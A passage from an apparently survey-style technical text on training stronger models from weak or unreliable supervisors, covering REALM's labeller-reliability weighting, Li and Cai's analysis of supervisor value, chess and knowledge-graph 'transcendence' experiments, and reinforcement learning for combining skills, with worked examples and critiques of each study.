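Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but erred independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of two-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities, not just their top answers.

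Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 language tasks. The more similar the teacher and student were before training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student. After accounting for those differences, it was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance. The remaining correlation fits Li and Cai's argument that a teacher's value depends on which errors the student inherits, but it doesn't establish the cause. For that, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

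On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and the teachers scored 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after learning from the teachers, compared with 86.3% for students trained on ground truth. But on 89.2% of questions, the teacher, the student trained on ground truth, or both were right. The score from ground-truth training, which is the usual ceiling, can therefore be too low, because a weak teacher may correctly answer questions that its student would miss even after training on correct labels.

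The weakly trained students learned only some of this extra knowledge. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ground-truth student got wrong. Goel and colleagues credit the teacher for all of these correct answers, which is too generous. Two training runs of the same model can give different answers to questions it finds difficult, so some of the correct answers may have been luck.

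Any method that discards labels that differ from the student's predictions will remove some mistakes, but also some correct labels from the specialist that the student has not learned to predict. For example, if a rare breed is never among the student's top guesses, the method may remove the labels the student needs to learn that breed.

Similarity between models can also distort evaluation. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and every judge graded more leniently when the other model resembled it. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

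Better models may make both problems worse. Two studies, one by Kim, Garg and colleagues and the other by Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Future teachers and students may therefore have less to learn from each other.

### How closely model specialists resemble people

The ImageNet specialists are more alike than a cardiologist and an oncologist. All eight share the same AlexNet and differ only in the last layer, so if the shared layers can't distinguish two kinds of fur, no specialist can. Human specialists have different training and can gather different evidence, such as a heart tracing or a biopsy. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that teachers that differ only in their random starting values may not capture the diversity of human experts. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate what a group of people could teach.

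In other ways, the experiments are too optimistic. The ImageNet specialists divide the classes with no gaps or overlaps, unlike medical specialists. Their labels also cost almost nothing, so one generalist and levels of two, four and eight specialists can all label every image. That makes 15 labels per image, or 600,000 for 40,000 images. The student uses at most one label per image at each level, so at most 160,000 in all. A hospital couldn't ask eight doctors to diagnose every patient and then ignore seven of the diagnoses. It would have to choose the doctor first, using the student's prediction or a note of the patient's symptoms.

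EnsemW2S and the method of Yu and colleagues would be even harder to use with human teachers, because both methods need a probability or score for every possible next token. Co-supervised learning and RAVEN can work with ordinary labels.

People can also say that a case is outside their field, as a cardiologist does when referring a patient with a broken leg to someone else. The dog specialist had to name a breed even when shown the sled. Yin and colleagues built their method on "outside my field" answers, but none of the methods in this section for training a stronger student use them.

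## Labellers of unknown reliability

Co-supervised learning and RAVEN, like voting, need several labels for every example, so a hospital that can pay for only one diagnosis per patient can't use them. When each example has only one label, Dawid and Skene's method estimates that every labeller is perfect, because it starts from the majority answer, which is then always the labeller's own.

The hospital does know which doctor made each diagnosis. If the training method could use this alone to identify which doctors are usually right, the student could learn mostly from them.

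### Using the student to check the labellers

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, first train the student on all the labels. They then estimate each labeller's reliability from how often the labeller agrees with the student's predictions, and retrain the student with the labels weighted by these estimates.

Suppose some labellers always classify pictures correctly and others pick one of ten classes at random. A student model trained on all their labels might be right 70% of the time. It would agree with a perfect labeller on 70% of pictures and with a random one on 10%. A few dozen pictures per labeller are enough to tell the two kinds apart, even if no picture has more than one label.

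This fails if the student memorises its labels, because it then agrees with every labeller and they all look perfect. Khetan and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a student that can learn the truth almost exactly, labellers who are better than chance on average, and many labels from each labeller.

They also asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on one label each for many examples or several labels each for a few. According to their theory, for two-option questions and equally good labellers, one label each is better once the labellers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their image tests, one label each was best even when only about a fifth of the simulated labellers were reliable. Their method improved results only slightly on real data with plenty of labels. On photos with about nine labels each, it reached an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for Dawid and Skene's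 method, 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for training on ground truth.

### How REALM weighs a label

REALM, which Ghiasvand and colleagues published in 2026, applies the same idea to language models but learns the reliabilities and the student together. It treats each label as a mixture of the student's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{labeller } i \text{ answers } y) = \beta_i\, P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

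Here $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the student assigns to answer $y$, $K$ is the number of options, and $\beta_i$ is the labeller's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the student and the reliabilities to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If every $\beta_i$ is 1, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a labeller chooses option B on a four-option question, and the student currently gives B a probability of 20%. If the labeller's reliability is 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.205, and the first term is 88% of the total. If the reliability is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.245, and the first term is only 8% of the total. The label therefore pulls the student towards B 88% as strongly as in ordinary training in the first case and 8% as strongly in the second, so the more reliable labeller's answer counts for about eleven times as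 much.

A labeller's estimated reliability rises when the student gives the label a higher probability than random guessing would, and falls when the probability is lower. In this example, 20% is below the 25% for guessing, so the estimate would fall slightly for either labeller.

The learned reliability differs from accuracy because someone who guesses is sometimes right. If the student knows the right answers, a labeller with reliability $\beta$ is right with probability $\beta + (1-\beta)/K$. A labeller who is right half the time on four-option questions should get a reliability of 0.33, and REALM learned that value on one such test. Ghiasvand and colleagues compare the learned values directly with accuracy, which makes some of the estimates look further off than they are.

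### Results with real crowds

The main tests used public datasets that record who gave each label. The students were Flan-T5 models, small language models that can already follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy of the 250-million-parameter version.

| | Personal attacks (Wikipedia comments) | Toxicity (Wikipedia comments) | Sentiment (film reviews) | Emotions (Reddit comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
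| One label each, ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% | 62.1% |
| One label each, REALM | 92.4% | 67.8% | 87.0% | 62.5% |
| All labels, best other method | 91.6% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 61.6% |
| All labels, REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |
| Ground truth | 96.3% | 74.4% | 90.8% | 70.2% |

On the first three datasets, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points, averaged across this student and one three times larger. The average margin was 4.2 points with one label per example and 1.6 points with all the labels, where majority voting and Dawid-Skene aggregation could compete.

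The Reddit dataset, GoEmotions, was a control. Trained raters of similar quality had labelled it, so their reliability varied little, and using REALM made almost no difference.

However, Ghiasvand and colleagues ranked the labellers by agreement with the correct answers and kept only the best and worst, with 150 of each for every set of Wikipedia comments. Good and bad labellers are easier to tell apart without those in between, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary crowd.

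When each example had one label, the only baseline was ordinary training. The method of Khetan and colleagues also works in that setting and would have been a harder test.

### Results with simulated labellers

For more control, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three labellers on five multiple-choice tests, with one label per question. They varied the labellers' accuracies, the pattern of their mistakes and the size of the student. In the hardest case, one labeller was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. There were 162 configurations, including tests that combined several tasks. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of them, and its average gain across all 162 was 5.0 points.

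The average depends heavily on eight configurations of PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, which supply about a quarter of the total gain. In all eight, wrong labels were at least as common as right ones. The researchers call the 10% labellers "near-random", but random guessing would score 25% on a four-option question and 50% on a two-option one. On PIQA, these labellers nearly always gave the reverse of the correct answer. About 63% of the labels were then wrong, and with ordinary training the largest student learned the reversed answers and scored 26.3%. It scored 76.5% with REALM and 77.8% when trained on ground truth.

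Another problem affects 18 of the 162 configurations. In one pattern of mistakes, each labeller's wrong answer is a fixed number of places after the correct one, wrapping around to the first option after the last. With only two or three options, this rule can lead back to the correct answer. The second labeller's "mistakes" on PIQA were all correct, and so were the third labeller's on PubMedQA, a three-option medical test. This would explain why ordinary training got identical scores on PIQA for all three sets of accuracies.

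Without these faulty runs, which account for seven of REALM's ten losses, its record would be 141 wins out of 144. But they also revealed a weakness, because in three of them REALM scored 1.6 to 4.0 points below ordinary training on PubMedQA when all the labellers were right at least 90% of the time. The training set had only 450 questions, so this may not happen with more data. Still, GoEmotions alone doesn't show that REALM is harmless when all the labellers are good.

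The students had at most 780 million parameters. In the simulations, REALM usually helped larger students more, but on the personal-attack comments with one label each, it gained 7.7 points with the smaller student and 3.5 with the larger. Nobody has shown how much REALM would help a current large model, which might resist bad labels even without it.

### A reliability for each labeller and task

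A single reliability $\beta_i$ for each labeller, like RAVEN's single weight for each teacher, can't distinguish between specialists who are equally accurate overall. REALM can instead learn $\beta_{i,t}$, the reliability of labeller $i$ on task $t$.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on three question sets at once, two on science and one of riddles. Each of the three simulated labellers was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% of the time on the other two. All three were therefore right about 37% of the time overall, and a single reliability score for each could not have distinguished them.

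When the labellers' mistakes favoured one particular wrong option, the largest student scored 60.44% with REALM, 48.69% with ordinary training and 64.76% with ground truth, so REALM closed almost three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and ground truth. This was the largest gain in the combined tests. When the mistakes were spread evenly, the student scored 61.38% with REALM and 54.90% with ordinary training. When each labeller was good at two of the three tasks, REALM added only one to two points because most labels were already correct.

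The comparison was only with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a separate reliability for each task.

REALM was also told which question set each question came from. A hospital could similarly record the field of each case, then use the learned table to choose which labeller to ask about new cases in each field. If a patient's field is unknown, it could use the student's choice of specialist, as in co-supervised learning. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest estimating reliability from the text of each question instead, but leave this to future work. RAVEN became less accurate when it used a separate weight for every example.

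### When the labels support two opposite answers

On PIQA, with one good labeller and two who are nearly always wrong, a student that learned the reverse of every correct answer would fit the labels better than one that learned the truth, because it would agree with two labellers instead of one. Something other than fit to the labels must therefore have led REALM to favour the good labeller, most likely the student's knowledge from before this training.

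The outcome depended on how quickly the reliabilities changed. When they changed slowly, the 250-million-parameter student learned the bad labels first and scored 40.9%, worse than guessing. When they changed quickly, it scored 65.7%. With nine bad labellers for every good one, even a fast setting gave only 43.6%. Choosing the speed by comparing accuracies requires some correct answers.

Agreement between labellers has the same weakness on two-option questions. If every correct answer were reversed, and each labeller who is right 90% of the time were instead right 10% of the time, the labels would look exactly the same.

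*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that when questions have three or more options, the pattern of answers can reveal how reliable each labeller is, even if all of them do worse than guessing. At least three labellers must have a reliability that differs from guessing, and each labeller's reliability must be the same on every question. Their mistakes must also be independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The even spread makes the result possible because labellers who are usually wrong then scatter their answers instead of agreeing on a false one.

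Real models often share wrong answers, but the method still worked fairly well. Rozza and colleagues combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions and reached 76.9% accuracy, about two percentage points more than the best single model. Weights learned from correct answers did not do significantly better. But every model had answered every question, which takes extra work that REALM avoids.

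Agreement can also mislead when there are several labels per question. When Ghiasvand and colleagues had all three simulated labellers answer every question, a student trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 19.4% on a four-option science test, below the 25% expected from guessing. A student trained with REALM on the same labels scored 56.6%. Two of the three labellers were right only 10% of the time, so REALM had to use the student for evidence from outside the group.

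### An inaccurate supervisor can be the better teacher

Knowing each labeller's accuracy exactly would not fully settle which labellers to learn from. Li and Cai showed, using formulas for a simplified student, that a mistake does no harm if the student can't copy it.

One supervisor might have an average squared error of 2, half from a mistake the student can copy and half from one it can't. A second supervisor makes only the mistake the student can't copy, but makes it twice as large, which raises the squared error from that mistake from 1 to 4. Adding any of the second supervisor's labels to the first's therefore makes the mix less accurate. But the second supervisor's student inherits no error, while the first's inherits an error of 1.

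Li and Cai prove that weights based on the supervisors' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weights, measured by how much the student's error exceeds what it would have been after training on ground truth. In a simulation with structured errors, the supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.34 with their value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure. All their experiments use artificial data, so it is unclear how often accuracy and value differ this much for real supervisors.

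### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Using this result requires knowing which of the supervisors' errors the student copies, and that depends on the truth. Li and Cai constructed two situations that show unlabelled data can't reveal it. Their example is easier to follow with invented medical tests.

Suppose each patient has three test results, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. Supervisor 1 scores a patient's illness as

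2 × first result + second result + third result

The student can use only the first two results, so it learns 2 × first + second. The correct score is ½ × first + third in world A and its negative, −½ × first − third, in world B. The patients, the supervisor's scores and the trained student are the same in both worlds.

For scores like these, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the multipliers. In world A, the supervisor's multipliers are off by 1.5, 1 and 0, so its error is 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 3.25. The student doesn't use the third result, so its multipliers are off by 1.5, 1 and 1, and its error is 4.25. The gain is the supervisor's error minus its student's, which here is −1.

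| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The student ignores the third test in both worlds. In world A this loses correct information, and in world B it removes a large mistake.

A second supervisor gives scores of −2 × first + second − third. Its results mirror the first supervisor's, so in world A its error is 11.25, its student's error is 8.25 and its gain is 3. This is the larger gain, but the student is much worse than the first supervisor's student, whose error is 4.25. Choosing the supervisor with the largest gain would be a mistake here, because gain compares a student only with its own supervisor. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can mislead in the same way when researchers compare students of different supervisors.

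The best student learns from a mixture of both supervisors. The best weight for supervisor 1 is 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B, which gives a student error of 2 in each world. Using world A's weights in world B gives an error of 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without correct labels can guarantee a lower error.

### What a few correct labels can settle

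For a student like this one, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[q^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f q]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over patients, $f$ is the correct score and $q$ is the part of the supervisor's score that the student drops. Here, $q$ is the third test result. The hospital can calculate the first term, which is 1, without any correct scores. The second needs the average of the correct score times the third result, which is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. The gain is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 or 1 + 2 = 3.

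If these are the only two possible worlds, a correct score for one patient is enough to tell them apart. The score multiplied by the patient's third result is always positive in world A and always negative in world B.

The hospital usually needs more labels, because it can't limit the possibilities to two. Closer decisions also take more labels. If the gain is half as large, telling whether it is positive takes about four times as many. Noisier labels raise the number too.

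In simulations by Li and Cai, the number of correct labels needed to judge supervisors' gains grew much more slowly than the number of supervisors. When all the gains depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors. When each gain depended on a different unknown quantity, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

Choosing weights has a similar cost. With $n$ correct labels, a suitable method gives the student an expected error above that of the best mixture of at most

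$$\frac{v^2 d}{n}$$

Here $v^2$ is a limit on the average squared size of the labels, after subtracting anything already known about the answer, and $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the candidate students differ. $d$ is at most one less than the number of supervisors and does not grow with the size of the student. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can make $d$ smaller still.

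In the example, $v^2$ is 2.25 and $d$ is 1. Nine correct labels lower the guaranteed limit to 0.25, which equal weights achieve without any, and 90 labels lower it to 0.025. A handful of labels may therefore be too few to justify departing from equal weights, unless the hospital can rule out most possible worlds.

It also matters which patients have correct labels. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, which would leave no correct labels for checking how the supervisors handle that disease. A hospital that knows each patient's field could avoid this by choosing some patients from every field.

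With enough correct labels, the hospital could train the student on those alone. In the settings Li and Cai analyse, weak supervisors are most useful when correct labels are scarce compared with the task's complexity and when some mixture of the supervisors already captures most of the truth.

### Why REALM can succeed without correct labels

REALM avoids this limit by assuming that a wrong label is a random guess and that a labeller is equally reliable on every question within a task. Li and Cai instead allow any pattern of errors. In their example, the supervisors' errors follow fixed rules that the student partly copies, and nothing in the data shows which part of a rule is wrong.

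They also examine a middle case, in which each supervisor's scores are a multiple of the truth plus an error that must be unrelated to what the other supervisors' students learn. With three or more supervisors, unlabelled data are then usually enough to work out everything needed to choose the weights except the overall scale of the truth. That scale can be negative, which would reverse every answer. REALM works with categories instead of scores, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but the same uncertainty about whether the answers were reversed arose with REALM on PIQA.

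The formulas for gain and weights also assume a linear student, for which training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing students trained on each supervisor separately. They don't describe REALM, which changes the weight of each label as the student learns.

The two-worlds argument also applies to REALM and any other method that receives the same data and starts from the same student in both worlds. Such a method will behave the same way in both, so it can't make the right choice in each. The student's earlier knowledge can favour the true world, but if that knowledge is wrong, REALM may rate the wrong labellers as reliable, and the mistake won't be detectable from the unlabelled data.

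A hospital could guard against the worst version of this by testing each labeller on five two-option questions with known answers. That is enough to tell a labeller who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 10% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of confusing them. Finer distinctions take more questions. To have a 95% chance of ranking a 70% labeller above a 60% one, the hospital would need to test each on about 120. It might do better to use those questions to compare the trained students, since the more accurate labeller is not always the better teacher.

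## Models trained on the writing of many narrow experts

REALM's labellers had to choose an answer to each question, but experts can also teach a model without judging anything. Language models learn most of what they know by imitating text that people wrote for other purposes, and each writer knew only a small part of what the model eventually learns. A model can sometimes outperform all of these writers, even though one might expect a perfect imitator to copy their mistakes and be only about as good as they are.

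### Chess players who make different mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained small models only on games by players rated below a cap. A rating summarises a player's results, and someone rated 500 higher than an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points in their games.

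The models trained on moves and results written as text, without a board or a list of the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage in the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the first. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

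These gains appeared only when the models nearly always played their most probable move. A model of this kind gives every possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how the software uses these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves at random in proportion to them. At a lower temperature $\tau$, the usual formula changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

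which favours the likelier moves. Near zero, the software always picks the likeliest one.

Suppose two players often face the same position. Each plays the good move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, but they blunder in different ways. A model that imitates both equally well would play as follows.

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
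| Model, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model, temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Picking the most likely move works like a vote in which every recorded move counts once. The good move wins because the blunders split the remaining votes. If both players preferred blunder A, it would have 60% of the votes, and a model sampled at a temperature near zero would play it every time. The model would be worse than either player, so the method depends on the players making different mistakes.

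Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator scores exactly the average of its experts, provided that each expert is equally likely to have produced any given example. It therefore can't outscore the best of them. At a low temperature, a model trained on even a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's mistakes are random, because the correct answer will still be the most common one.

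Lowering the temperature helped most in a few critical positions. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared at a cap of 1500 because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble an error-prone player rated 1500. To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. As they had predicted, variety fell as the cap rose.

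This is weak evidence because there were only three caps and the measure left out most of the middle of the game. The measure also can't distinguish a shared mistake from a good opening that all the players have learned. Alternatively, 1500 may be about the limit for a small model that can't see the board, since the other two models also stopped near there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. This supports the idea that the method removes errors outside chess too, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text. The researchers also say that removing errors is not evidence of new kinds of reasoning.

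### An invented world and its simulated experts

Chess players of similar strength all play the same game, while a cardiologist and a lawyer write about different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the chess work to experts with different knowledge. They describe three ways in which a model can outperform everyone it imitates:

- In denoising, the experts write about the same things and their errors cancel out.
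- In selection, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it.
- In generalization, the model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer.

To control what each expert knew, the researchers built an artificial world in the form of a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is an entity (a person, place or thing) and each link is a fact about two of them. They copied the structure of real data from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones, so that no model could have learned the facts before the experiment. The graph had about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss.

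Each simulated expert is a program with its own copy of the graph, in which some facts are wrong. To create an error, the researchers replaced one of the two entities in a fact with another of the same type, so a wrong place of death is still a place. The expert repeatedly picks an entity and writes a paragraph of simple sentences about it. The researchers trained a language model on all the experts' paragraphs and then asked it to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

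For denoising, every expert wrote about the whole graph, each with its own random set of errors. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts are right and the errors of the other 80 are spread over many entities, so the right answer is usually the most common one. As in chess, the model needs a low temperature to pick the most common answer reliably. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

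### Writing about what one knows

Denoising fails when people outside a field share the same misconception. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know a subject write more about it than the people who don't. This has the same effect as routing each question to an expert, except that nobody has to do the routing.

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outperform both only if

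$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the chance that a piece of text about $x$ comes from $a$. The average is over the test questions. In words, the experts who do better on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it.

Suppose half the questions are about hearts and half are about cancer. A cardiologist and an oncologist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other, so each scores 70% overall. Each writes 80% of the text in their own field. On a heart question, the cardiologist's accuracy is 0.4 higher than the oncologist's and the cardiologist's share of the text is 0.6 higher, so the product of the two differences is 0.24. The product is the same on a cancer question, so the condition holds. A model that imitates the text, even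 at a temperature of 1, is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time.

If each doctor writes half the text on each subject, the product is zero and the model scores 70%, the same as the doctors. If each writes only 20% of the text in their own field, the model scores 58%.

The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. For example, one doctor might be right 90% of the time on everything and the other 50%, with the better doctor writing 80% of the text. The average product is again 0.24 and the model again scores 82%, but this is now below the better doctor's 90%.

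In their selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert a different accuracy on each group. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how strongly experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy $s$ on a group included a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, an expert who is 90% accurate on a group includes its facts nine times as often as one who is 10% accurate. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, the probabilities are 92% and 28%, so the better expert includes them only about three times as often.

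The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. The model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Small departures from $\alpha = 1$ matter most for rare knowledge. Suppose one expert knows a group of facts perfectly and 99 others are wrong about all of them. When $\alpha = 1$, only the first expert writes about these facts. When $\alpha = 0.8$, each of the others includes a given fact 20% of the time, which produces about 20 wrong sentences for every correct one. The correct answer can then be the most common only if the wrong answers differ.

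The non-experts' errors probably did differ in this experiment. Abreu and colleagues describe a method that corrupts each expert's facts separately and doesn't give the non-experts a common false belief. The results therefore show that selective writing helps, but they don't test whether it overcomes shared misconceptions, as it is supposed to. In real life, the people who write most about a subject also don't always know it best. During a health scare, for example, worried members of the public may write far more than doctors.

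### Answers that no single expert has

Generalization is harder than denoising or selection, where somebody has already written the right answer. Suppose a cardiologist knows that a certain heart drug blocks an enzyme, and an oncologist knows that a certain cancer drug works only if that enzyme is active. Together, these facts imply that a patient shouldn't take both drugs, but neither doctor knows enough on their own to write that warning, or to confirm it if a model wrote it.

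Of the three, this is the closest to a problem that no supervisor can judge. Partial supervision would be most valuable here, because sending the question to the best expert would not help.

Abreu and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with questions that required two linked facts, such as who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Each expert knew one group of facts and wrote only true sentences. The training text contained six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert. Each test question combined facts known to different experts.

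| Method | Accuracy on questions that combine two experts' facts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut baseline | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied wording in the single-fact paragraphs | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The baseline is how often a model could be right without combining facts. When asked who governs a place, for example, it could ignore Glimmerhold and name the ruler who appears most often. So the fairest measure of combining is the 14 percentage points between the 20% baseline and the model's score of 34%. The model knew almost all the individual facts, so it would have scored close to 100% if it could combine them reliably.

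The number of two-fact examples made a clear difference, with accuracy rising steadily as the researchers added more. They explain this with an argument about simplicity. A model could memorise every two-fact answer, which takes one entry per example, or it could store the single facts and learn a general method for linking them. Once there are enough examples, the second strategy is simpler:

$$\text{two-fact examples} \geq \text{single facts} + \text{cost of linking}$$

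Storing 54,500 single facts and linking them should already have been simpler than memorizing 80,000 examples, unless the linking itself took up more space than 25,500 entries. The model still scored only 34%, so the argument may explain the trend, but a real network learns to combine facts much less readily than the argument implies. More examples may also be unavailable, because there are only so many pairs of linked facts where one expert knows both.

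Writing out the intermediate step helped much more. For example, when asked which award a film's screenwriter had won, the model first named the screenwriter and then the award, and was scored only on the award.

Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection. One expert has written about the film's screenwriter, and another about that person's awards. Once the model has named the screenwriter, it only has to recall one fact at a time, and each fact was known to some expert whose writing is in the training data.

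The written step could also help human supervisors. If the model writes that the heart drug blocks the enzyme and that the cancer drug needs it, the cardiologist can check the first statement and the oncologist the second. This works only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer and somebody checks that the conclusion follows from them.

The steps were unusually easy to find in this experiment because each question named both links in the right order. A doctor who asks why a patient's treatment stopped working hasn't said that the answer involves an enzyme, so a person or model has to think of that first.

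### Practising skills separately and together

Abreu and colleagues trained their models by imitation. Reinforcement learning might do better, because it rewards a model for a correct final answer and lets it find its own method. If specialists could each train the same model in one skill, and the model could then combine those skills unaided, nobody would have to supervise the combined task.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 small functions that change a string of letters, such as by removing repeated letters or vowels. The functions had uninformative names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess from the names what they did. The researchers first taught all 25 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs, where the output of one function is the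 input of the next.

| Functions in the test problem | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Under 25% | 64% |
| Three | Near 0% | 27–30% |
| Four | Near 0% | About 15% |

Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If it had applied one function after the other, with independent errors, it would have solved about 81% of pairs. Instead, it mostly failed to combine the functions. In more than half of its failures on three-function problems, it ignored the combination altogether, for example by working out only one of the functions.

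Both copies began from the same model, and the test used functions that neither had practised during reinforcement learning, so memorised pairs can't explain the gains. Another copy, trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems, so seeing combined problems was not enough.

On five-function problems, the gap between the starting model and the trained model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the starting model could already solve the harder problems occasionally and training only made those solutions more frequent. If that were so, giving both models many attempts should have closed the gap. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a similar result for a model whose earlier training data they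 knew in full. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to reach a target number. On three-number problems, a model that knew the basics of the game scored 17%. It scored 20% after practice on single string functions and 35% when that practice included pairs of functions. It had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. A model that had practised pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

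Separate practice wasn't enough in other experiments either. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained a model on pairs of maths skills, one skill at a time. Practice on one geometry skill raised accuracy by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but accuracy on problems that needed both skills in a pair usually rose little or not at all.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three families of models, using tasks such as adding and deleting items in a list. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did little for the combined tasks. Both groups of models trained for the same number of steps, but each combined problem contains several operations, so the models trained on combined tasks got more practice per step.

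The clearest result from He and colleagues comes from a task in which models had to split a problem into branches, solve each and merge the results, much as a team might combine two specialists' findings. Models trained only on the individual operations fell to almost zero accuracy on longer problems. Training on whole problems helped considerably, but accuracy still dropped sharply as the problems grew. Extra practice probably doesn't explain the difference, since all the models were nearly perfect at the individual operations.

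He and colleagues give two reasons why separate practice transfers poorly. Errors build up over many steps, as they can in book summaries, and combined problems lead to situations that separate practice seldom covers, such as having to choose which branch to work on next.

Learning separate skills first still helps a model learn to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about invented biographies. Some questions required one fact from the model's memory and another from a passage it had just been given. A model trained to imitate correct answers that used only one source at a time scored between 24% and 35% on questions that needed both. Reinforcement learning on questions that needed both then improved it greatly, including on types of relation absent from its training questions. This worked well only if the model had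 first learned to use each source separately.

It is less clear whether a model also needs some combined examples before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts had no effect unless the model had already imitated solutions to two-part problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Yuan's model practised on two-part problems, which it could sometimes solve from the start, while a model that never solves a five-part problem gets no reward to learn from.

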